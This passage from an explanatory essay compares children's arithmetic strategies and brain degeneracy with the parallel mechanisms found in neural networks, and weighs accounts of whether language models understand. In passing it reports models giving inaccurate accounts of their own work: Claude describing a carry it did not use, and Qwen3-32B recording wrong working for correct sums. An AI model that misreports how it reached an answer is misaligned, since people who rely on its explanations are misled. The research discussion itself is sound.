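If the simulation chooses to retrieve an answer from memory, it picks one in the same way, according to how strongly it associates each answer with the problem. For 2 + 1, the answer 3 has 80% of the total strength, so the simulation retrieves it 80% of the time. It gives the retrieved answer only if its strength exceeds a threshold. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers, so retrieval is more likely to fail. When it fails, the simulation chooses a strategy again and may count instead.

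Counting thus acts as a backup for memory and gradually becomes unnecessary. Each time the simulation counts correctly, it associates the problem more strongly with the right answer, which makes retrieval more likely to succeed next time. The simulation reproduces many of the children's errors and choices without a separate process for reasoning about which strategy is best, which shows that children wouldn't need such a process, though they might still have one.

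### Exact and approximate arithmetic

Children's reports describe strategies that take seconds to carry out. Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) looked for separate mechanisms underlying such strategies by combining experiments on bilingual people with brain imaging. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, they concluded that exact arithmetic depends partly on language, while approximate arithmetic depends on a sense of size independent of language.

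Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), in *Language and number*, describe the bilingual experiments in detail. In the first, eight students who had grown up speaking Russian and learned English as teenagers practised some problems in each language. The exact problems were sums such as 54 + 48 and additions in base 6 or base 8. The approximate problems were estimates of cube roots and logarithms. After two days of training, they took tests in both languages.

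The students solved the exact problems faster in the language they had trained in, even when that was English, but solved the approximate ones equally fast in both languages. Practice with estimates also carried over fully to new numbers, whereas the students solved new exact sums more slowly than the ones they had practised.

Slow translation of unfamiliar number words doesn't seem to explain the result. Half the problems used numbers that the students had also met in different problems in the other language, but this did not make them faster in the untrained language. Because cube roots differ from sums in other ways besides being approximate, a second experiment used addition for both the exact and the approximate conditions. Again, only exact answers depended on the language of training.

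*Number transcoding in bilinguals* reports that other researchers found the same drop in performance when German–French bilingual pupils switched languages. The broader claim about language is less secure, and *The relation between language and arithmetic in bilinguals* cites studies of patients and of brain activity both for and against it. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic*, which measured blood oxygen with near-infrared light, found no connection between exact arithmetic on multi-digit numbers and the brain's language network. It suggests that earlier studies often used single-digit sums, which people can recall as facts, while longer sums require calculation.

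This could also fit the bilingual results, because the students repeated the same two-digit sums so often that they may have remembered the answers as phrases. "Exact arithmetic" would then cover at least two mechanisms, one for recalling answers and one for working them out.

*Understanding dissociations in dyscalculia* (Stanescu-Cosson, Pinel and colleagues, 2000) describes the imaging more fully. Seven volunteers solved additions in a scanner, and twelve others did so while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the exact task, they chose between the right answer and a nearby wrong one. In the approximate task, both answers were wrong and they chose the more plausible one. Average response times did not differ between the tasks, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the results.

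Estimation produced more activity in the intraparietal sulci, grooves in the upper back of both halves of the brain. Exact calculation produced more activity in other regions, including part of the left frontal lobe. The electrical signals for the two tasks began to differ about 216 milliseconds after the sum appeared, before the volunteers had seen the possible answers.

But the two networks overlap. Exact sums with larger numbers increased activity in the same intraparietal regions as estimation did, and those regions were also active when volunteers matched letters. Stanescu-Cosson and colleagues describe the difference as one of emphasis, because people may calculate exactly even when a task only requires an estimate.

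Brain damage provides stronger evidence that a person can lose one of these abilities and keep another. Patient N.A.U., who had extensive damage to the back of the left hemisphere, repeatedly accepted 2 + 2 = 3 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Of two other patients, one had trouble with subtraction and with finding the middle of a numerical interval but had kept much of the multiplication table, while the other had lost simple multiplication but still understood quantities. If both of these patients had damage to a single arithmetic system, the harder operation should have suffered more in both.

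### Different brain structures for one job

These patients lost abilities, but damage to a brain region can also leave a person's performance unchanged. One reason may be degeneracy, which *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. In a neural network, two degenerate systems would count as redundant mechanisms.

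Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why neuroscientists can miss that a person has more than one mechanism for a task. Suppose regions A and B can each support the task alone. A scan of a healthy person shows activity in both regions, but doesn't show that either would be enough. A patient who has lost only A can still do the task with B, so A seems unimportant, which is the same OR problem that occurs in network ablations.

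Price and Friston propose alternating between brain imaging and lesion studies. Researchers scan patients who can still do the task despite brain damage, identify the regions that remain active, and then look for patients who have lost those regions as well. Conditional co-ablation follows similar logic in neural networks, except that researchers can choose which components to remove instead of having to find patients with the relevant damage.

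Price, Mummery and Moore (1999), in *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*, applied this approach to judgements about similarity of meaning. Healthy people activated left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal regions, while the damage known to cause difficulties with meaning was in the temporal and parietal regions. Activity in a region therefore doesn't show that the task requires that region. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers had hoped that scans and lesions together would identify the area that is necessary and sufficient for each behaviour. They came to accept, because of degeneracy, that there may be no such area.

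Degeneracy can also exist across individuals even if each has only one mechanism for the task. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated nerve circuits that produce the same rhythm with completely different connections and ion channels, the pores that control electrical signals in nerve cells. Recordings from real animals also showed the same rhythm despite differences in structure. But each animal might have only one way of producing it, just as two networks trained on modular addition can rely on different frequencies.

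*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions (2004)* makes the same distinction for human abilities. Two systems in one brain may both be active during a task, or one may stay dormant until the other fails. Alternatively, each person may have only one system, but not the same one as other people. The same injury would then impair some patients and not others, even though none of them had a backup system.

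Recovery after brain damage is also harder to interpret than self-repair in a network. A patient's brain can change over weeks or months, so a region that supports the task after a stroke may not have been able to do so before. When researchers ablate a component of a trained network, the weights stay fixed and the other components respond within the same run, so any compensation must come from something the network had already learned. The evidence for redundant mechanisms in intact systems is therefore stronger for networks than for human brains.

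### What people know about their own thinking

People might seem more unified than they are because they can give a single, confident account of what they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) questioned such accounts in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

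Reports can be much better than this. Siegler found that children's descriptions of how they added matched their solution times well. But in a study he did with Eric Jenkins, some descriptions were wrong. They gave four- and five-year-olds who did not yet use the min strategy seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy. Some knew they had found a better method, while others audibly started from the larger number and right afterwards said they had counted from one.

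People may report a process more accurately when it has steps they can observe, such as counting aloud. The position of a pair of stockings influences whether someone chooses it, but involves no such step. If observable steps do make reports more accurate, a person's account is better evidence about which strategy they used than about the mechanisms that carried it out or led the person to choose it.

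People can also misjudge how well they understand something. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they wrote detailed explanations of how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. Most people can use a zip even if they can't explain how it works, so being able to do something is weak evidence of being able to explain it.

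Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, which would give people at least two ways to approach many tasks. This division may be too simple. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that the features assigned to each kind, such as being fast, unconscious and unintentional, often don't occur together. Arithmetic doesn't fit the division well either. The children Siegler studied used five strategies, and recalling an answer can be fast even when a person does it on purpose and can report it afterwards.

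### People and networks compared

Researchers have found that people and networks both use several methods for one task, tolerate damage, and give inaccurate self-reports. Differences between them are harder to establish. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models differ from human cognition in using varied mechanisms in parallel. Siegler's research with children seems to support this, since the children described using a single strategy on each problem.

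But the comparison mixes two levels of description. A child's strategy takes seconds and involves a lot of brain activity, while an attention head performs one operation within a single layer. Siegler's method also assigned one strategy to each trial, so it could not reveal other processes running at the same time. A language model's written reasoning can likewise describe a single method, even though many components contribute to every word.

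Some evidence suggests that people also use mechanisms in parallel. Stanescu-Cosson and colleagues describe an experiment by Ashcraft and Stazyk in which people judged whether sums were correct. With large numbers, they rejected wildly wrong answers faster than they accepted right ones. Ashcraft and Stazyk concluded that a quick estimate runs alongside a slower exact calculation. The times alone don't prove this, because a person could estimate first and calculate only if the estimate was inconclusive. But Stanescu-Cosson and colleagues also cite evidence that people can't help recalling addition facts, which makes a strict sequence less likely.

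Claude and people may differ in how they combine rough and exact information. Claude needs both its rough pathway and its last-digit pathway. People can recall an exact answer without estimating, and they can reject 2 + 2 = 9 with only an estimate. None of the human experiments shows people combining an estimate with a separately calculated last digit, but the experiments weren't designed to look for this, so they don't rule it out.

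People can notice when a method is working badly. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, asked children in third, fifth and seventh grade to estimate sums such as 32 + 54. They told each child whether to round both numbers up or down, then let the child switch after one second. Rounding down gives 80, which is closer to the correct 86 than the 100 from rounding up. Children switched more often when they had started with the worse method, and older children more often based their decision on whether the starting method was the worse one. Because the experiment offered the chance to switch, it doesn't show how often children would notice a poor method unprompted.

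A transformer can resolve a conflict between mechanisms without detecting it, by adding up their contributions. Copy-suppression heads react to what earlier heads have promoted, but that doesn't show that the model can detect when its methods conflict. The information needed to detect a conflict may still be available, since closely matched answers receive similar probabilities. Siegler's simulation uses comparable information to reject a weak answer and try again. To test whether language models do the same, researchers could make two internal mechanisms favour different answers and check whether the model expresses doubt or changes its method.

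The idea that explaining, doing and correcting go together more closely in people than in models is also an assumption. The children who misdescribed their counting could add, and people who use zips often can't explain them. Claude similarly gave a mistaken account of how it adds. A fair test would have people and models solve problems, explain the solutions and find errors across many topics, then measure how well success at one of these tasks predicts success at the others. It would have to compare the skills within each person, because differences in general ability or schooling could make them seem connected across a group.

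Working memory affects which methods people can use. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* describes Dupont-Boime and Thevenot's study of six-year-olds. Children with more working memory were more likely to count up from one of the numbers, especially when the sum was above 10. Children with less working memory more often showed both numbers on their fingers, which worked reasonably well for sums up to 10 but less well for larger ones. Fingers can hold part of a problem outside the head, but the study doesn't show that they connect otherwise separate mechanisms.

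Teaching may make people's methods more alike, but each person may still use more than one. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, 98% of the younger children and 90% of the older ones used the standard right-to-left method at least once, but 86% of the younger children and 68% of the older ones also counted at least once. The older children were more likely than the younger ones to recall answers or work from left to right.

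Writing could help a person by keeping intermediate results where they can check them, and a language model can use its own written steps in a similar way. But a model's written explanation isn't always connected to its answer. Qwen3-32B, for example, recorded its working incorrectly for sums it got right. Researchers would need to score people's written working on the same sums to find out whether people do the same.

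## Can a collection of partial mechanisms count as understanding?

The answer depends partly on what understanding requires, which philosophers disagree about. Queloz and Beckmann survey the main proposals. Grimm and Riggs, among others, describe understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. Friedman and Kitcher emphasise bringing many cases under a few principles. Hills and de Regt focus on abilities, such as explaining something and applying the explanation to new cases. Causal accounts require knowing what would happen if something changed.

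A model with parallel mechanisms can still grasp connections, since different pathways can represent different connections. But its understanding may not be unified, because it could cover its cases with many narrow rules and no general principle. Its explanations may also fail to describe how it reached an answer, because different mechanisms may produce the two. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used other mechanisms to find the sum.

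The link between a model's explanation and the method it uses matters even if we define understanding by behaviour alone. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines it as the ability to answer a subject's questions satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so an explanation is valuable evidence because it in effect answers many similar ones at once. But it does so only if the model would answer those other questions with the method it explained.

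### Compression and fractured understanding

Unification comes in degrees, and Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests a way to measure it. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the thing itself, and the system can use the model to work out the property. Memorising differs from understanding in that it doesn't compress the data. A hypothesis $H$ compresses data $D$ if

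$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest description in bits. The left side is the cost of stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained. The right side is the cost of listing the data.

In modular addition with $p = 113$, each answer needs about 6.8 bits, so listing the answers to all 12,769 pairs takes about 87,000 bits. Nanda and colleagues found a method that uses a single formula with five frequencies, which takes far fewer bits to describe. Dropping four of the frequencies would shorten the description only slightly. Parallel mechanisms that all follow one rule can therefore be highly unified, whereas hundreds of unrelated heuristics would need a much longer description.

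Compression isn't enough for understanding. A classifier that recognises objects by their usual backgrounds also compresses its training data, but it relies on a regularity that is accidental to the photographs. Freeborn also allows for deeper and shallower understanding. For example, Kepler could predict the planets' positions from elliptical orbits, Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square force, and Gauss traced the inverse square to a field that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space.

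Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep networks often have some understanding but rarely reach this ideal. On this view, their knowledge tends to consist of locally reliable fragments, expressed in variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject. The paper's four worked examples, which include modular addition and the board game Othello, are all successes, so they are better evidence that networks can understand something than that their understanding is usually fractured. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, because that would require establishing first whether they understand language and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

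Queloz and Beckmann object that the word "fractured" suggests something that was once whole. But the two accounts mostly apply different standards to similar facts. Freeborn compares networks with the best scientific theories, while Queloz and Beckmann ask which of a network's outputs deserve trust.

### Three levels and a motley mix

In their 2025 paper, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence:

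- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set it to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without ever receiving the board or the rules. Researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that internal position, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.
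- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as in modular addition.

A single model can contain mechanisms from all of these levels alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts, which Beckmann and Queloz call a motley mix. Othello-GPT, for example, also has narrow rules about particular squares, and neurons that track how late in the game it is and favour moves common at that stage. In language models, the parts of this mix are partly separable. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which removing one class of weights suppressed the recitation of memorised text but largely preserved logical reasoning.

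In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz concluded that a mix of mechanisms undermines trust. One can't tell from good performance whether a general principle or many shallow heuristics produced it, and heuristics may outweigh a principle the model has. Yet they present the five frequencies in modular addition both as principled understanding and as a first glimpse of the mix. The problem is therefore that the mechanisms differ in quality, not simply that several operate in parallel.

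### The polyphonic account

They are more optimistic in their September 2026 paper, which compares a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes on a table for their successors. No juror knows the whole case, but the jury may still reach its verdict for good reasons.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish coalitions, which consist of complementary pathways, from alternative circuits, which are redundant. A model can combine the two by having several coalitions for one task. They quote a similar idea from a 2024 essay by Jacob Andreas, which describes language models as "collections of competing mechanisms". Andreas sees an advantage in this, because quick heuristics let a model do more in a single pass through its layers.

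Their definition of understanding relies on "sound circuitry", a set of features, connections and circuits whose structure matches the relevant structure of the subject, and not by luck. The circuitry must also use that match in a way that would reliably give correct results if the model applied it properly.

In a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain below her right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggests visual disturbances. The symptoms in the prompt activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activate features for other symptoms of the disease. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of bile-duct disease. This result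 supports trusting the model on similar diagnoses, but it reveals little about how the model handles medicine in general.

For a model to understand what it is doing in a given case, it has to meet four conditions:

1. It contains sound circuitry for the task.
2. The case activates that circuitry.
3. Other mechanisms apply the circuitry to the case correctly, for example by giving it the right information.
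4. The circuitry's contribution determines the output, so other mechanisms don't outvote it.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model applies it correctly and lets it determine the output. Suppose one model always uses a rule that covers 70% of cases, while another has a rule that covers every case but uses it only 70% of the time. If they are wrong otherwise, both score 70%, but to improve, the first has to learn a better rule and the second has to use its existing rule more consistently.

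There is some evidence that a model can contain useful mechanisms but fail to use them at the right time. Venhoff and colleagues found that a base model already contained the activity patterns for planning, checking and backtracking that appear in a model trained to reason. A simple classifier that selected the next step and steered the base model towards it closed most of the performance gap between the two models.

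### Inferring a lack of understanding from an idle circuit

What Queloz and Beckmann call the localisation fallacy rests on the unstated assumption that a model has only one sound circuit for a task. Researchers commit it if they find a sound circuit, later find cases in which it is inactive, and conclude that no sound circuitry is producing the answers in those cases, so the model doesn't understand them and perhaps never understood the subject.

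Name completion in GPT-2 small shows how the inference can fail. The model can still find the right name without its name mover heads, partly because backup heads then contribute more.

Othello-GPT is a harder case. Beckmann and Queloz report that the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, and that researchers suspect it switches to simpler heuristics. If so, the circuit's inactivity correctly indicates that the model has stopped using that representation, but this wouldn't cast doubt on its understanding of earlier positions.

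How strongly an idle circuit counts as evidence depends on what the model can do without it. Removing a copying circuit from the Pythia models left almost no accuracy, so finding that circuit idle would be a strong warning. Queloz and Beckmann's main evidence for alternative circuits is the set of twenty that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. This evidence is weaker than it seems because those circuits may not be independent of one another in the full model.

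### Inferring a lack of understanding from a heuristic

The second mistake, called the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that a model doesn't understand because its answer depends partly on a crude heuristic. The reasoning is that the heuristic alone would not be sound, so the answer didn't come from sound circuitry.

It is often reasonable to conclude that a person who relies on a heuristic doesn't understand the problem. For example, a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" will answer 7 instead of 3 to "Ann has 5 apples, 2 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" Claude's rough estimate of 92 for 36 + 59 would also be wrong by itself, but the last-digit pathway corrects it. Here the heuristic is part of the sound circuitry, so excluding it would be a mistake.

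The suspicion is correct for the film-review classifier. Its response to actors' names helped with many reviews, just as Claude's estimate helps with sums, but an actor's name has no bearing on whether a review is positive. Claude's estimate stays informative on new sums because the size of a sum depends on the numbers being added.

Queloz and Beckmann are right that finding a heuristic doesn't settle whether a model understands. But once one is found, they have to show that the other pathways reliably correct it across the cases in which someone wants to trust the model.

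### One taxi model, two readings

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the model had to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time.

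A model can do this with a poor map, because many intersections allow the same turns. The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how well a model does this. Even the random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1.

They also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

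Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and disagreed. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from it. The model also used this information, because when they changed its internal representation of its position to an intersection one move from the destination, it usually chose the correct turn from there. A separate signal, which they call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant destinations.

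Researchers trace most of the model's illegal turns to errors about where the taxi is. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so if the signal for the true position is weak, noise can activate a wrong intersection. Many of these location errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. Serious errors are more common when the taxi is deep into a ride but still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training.

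To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the signal for the correct position after every move. The table compares the results with those from the original models and a smaller model. An intersection counts as identified if it was recognised with at least 90% accuracy.

| Model | Intersections identified | Rides with only legal turns | Detour rides completed | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
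| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Altered shortest paths | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, position corrected | – | 97.3% | 71.9% | 0.69 |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |

Correcting the position removed about two thirds of the failures in the test of legal turns. This is good evidence that the map was usable and that the model sometimes represented its location incorrectly. The random-error test by Vafa and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because confusing one intersection with another produces errors that aren't random. The compression score also depends on route length. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model almost always represented the shared intersection correctly.

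However, 28% of detour rides still failed after the correction. The smaller model made only a third as many position errors, but its compression score was no higher, so those errors may not fully explain the score. The defence also applies only to the models trained on random walks. The internal evidence from the other two models supports the original conclusion that they lacked a good map.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the valid routes, so a model that often misreads its position fails, however good its internal map is. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the random-walk model has a deep understanding of the map with a limited hold. The model is unreliable either way, but the two diagnoses suggest different repairs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) avoids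 some of the ambiguity by testing models on routes that need no more planning than those in training, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from the map.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from models that explain a concept and then misuse it. They point out that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. A model that passes the keystone but still has the concept wrong has "potemkin understanding", a term that refers to fake villages.

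For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. When asked to complete one, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples of it. The reported failure rate for classifying examples was 0.55, but the researchers had doubled this figure so that guessing would score 1, so about 28% of the answers were wrong.

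Models also gave inconsistent answers. When researchers asked them to produce an example of a concept and later to judge it, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate ranged from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, models graded their own answers to related questions, and there was disagreement in about 31% of cases.

These results are strong evidence that those models could define a concept well and still misuse it. The contrast with people is less certain, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something in GPT-4o must have produced the correct explanation and the correct judgement about the rhyme. The circuitry for writing rhymes might have been absent, inactive, misapplied or overridden by other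 circuitry. We can't tell which from the poem, so the example doesn't establish that the model had sound circuitry for writing rhymes.

The gap between explaining and doing also appears in newer models. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) asked models to explain how background information should affect a forecast and then to make the forecast. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave an accurate explanation and improved the forecast in 75% of cases. Larger models explained much better than smaller ones, but even the largest sometimes failed to apply a correct explanation. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), models were better at identifying and formulating mathematical modelling problems than at solving them, though this may be because the later stages are harder.

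*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such failures to a structural separation between the pathways for interpreting instructions and those for carrying them out. The separation is probably not complete, because the models in the forecasting study often succeeded at both and never gave an incorrect explanation with an improved forecast.

### Doing without the word

Some critics refuse to apply the word "understanding" to language models at all, saying that a model only transforms numbers and matches statistical patterns. Others think it doesn't matter whether a model understands as long as its outputs are good.

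Queloz and Beckmann answer both with the example of a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's unusual diagnosis. The mathematical description of the model is the same whether the diagnosis is right or absurd. A benchmark score of 95% doesn't show whether this patient is among the 5% the model gets wrong. The model's record on similar patients would help, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is trying to find out. So the doctor has to ask whether the model's process follows those causes or only superficial patterns. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

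A critic could accept the distinction without using the word "understanding." The word encourages people to expect that a model that explains something well can also do it, which is one of the inferences Queloz and Beckmann want to discourage. A new technical term might draw the same distinction with less risk of confusion. Queloz and Beckmann therefore make a stronger case for examining a model's internal processes than for calling some of them understanding.

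### Applying the definition to the largest models

Most of the evidence for the polyphonic account comes from fairly small models. The largest models have more capacity to memorise their training data, and nobody can reverse-engineer them completely. If understanding depends on internal circuitry, it may be impossible in practice to tell whether these models understand.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models at least show that transformers can form sound circuitry. They also cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better, for example because their extra capacity lets them learn procedures for rare tasks that a smaller model wouldn't learn. Finally, they argue that researchers can judge a model's understanding of one task without a complete map of the model, by checking whether its internal activity represents the relevant facts and whether changing that activity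 changes the answer as expected.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing a model on unfamiliar cases when researchers can't look inside it. Its answers should respond to relevant changes in wording but not to irrelevant ones. They add that system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, increasingly include evidence about internal mechanisms.

This reply is reasonable for positive claims about narrow tasks, but negative claims are much harder to support. Any sound coalition, anywhere in the network, would satisfy the definition, so researchers who don't find one may have missed it. The localisation fallacy is an error for the same reason, since alternative circuits may exist. Behavioural tests can show that a model is unreliable, but on Queloz and Beckmann's own account they can't show whether the cause is shallow understanding or a weak hold.

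The doctor also needs a judgement about one unusual patient. Evidence from other patients helps only if the same circuitry, or something equally sound, produces the answer this time. Checking that requires tracing the model's computation on this case. Lindsey and colleagues usually couldn't get a satisfying explanation from such tracing, even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much weaker model than those now in use.
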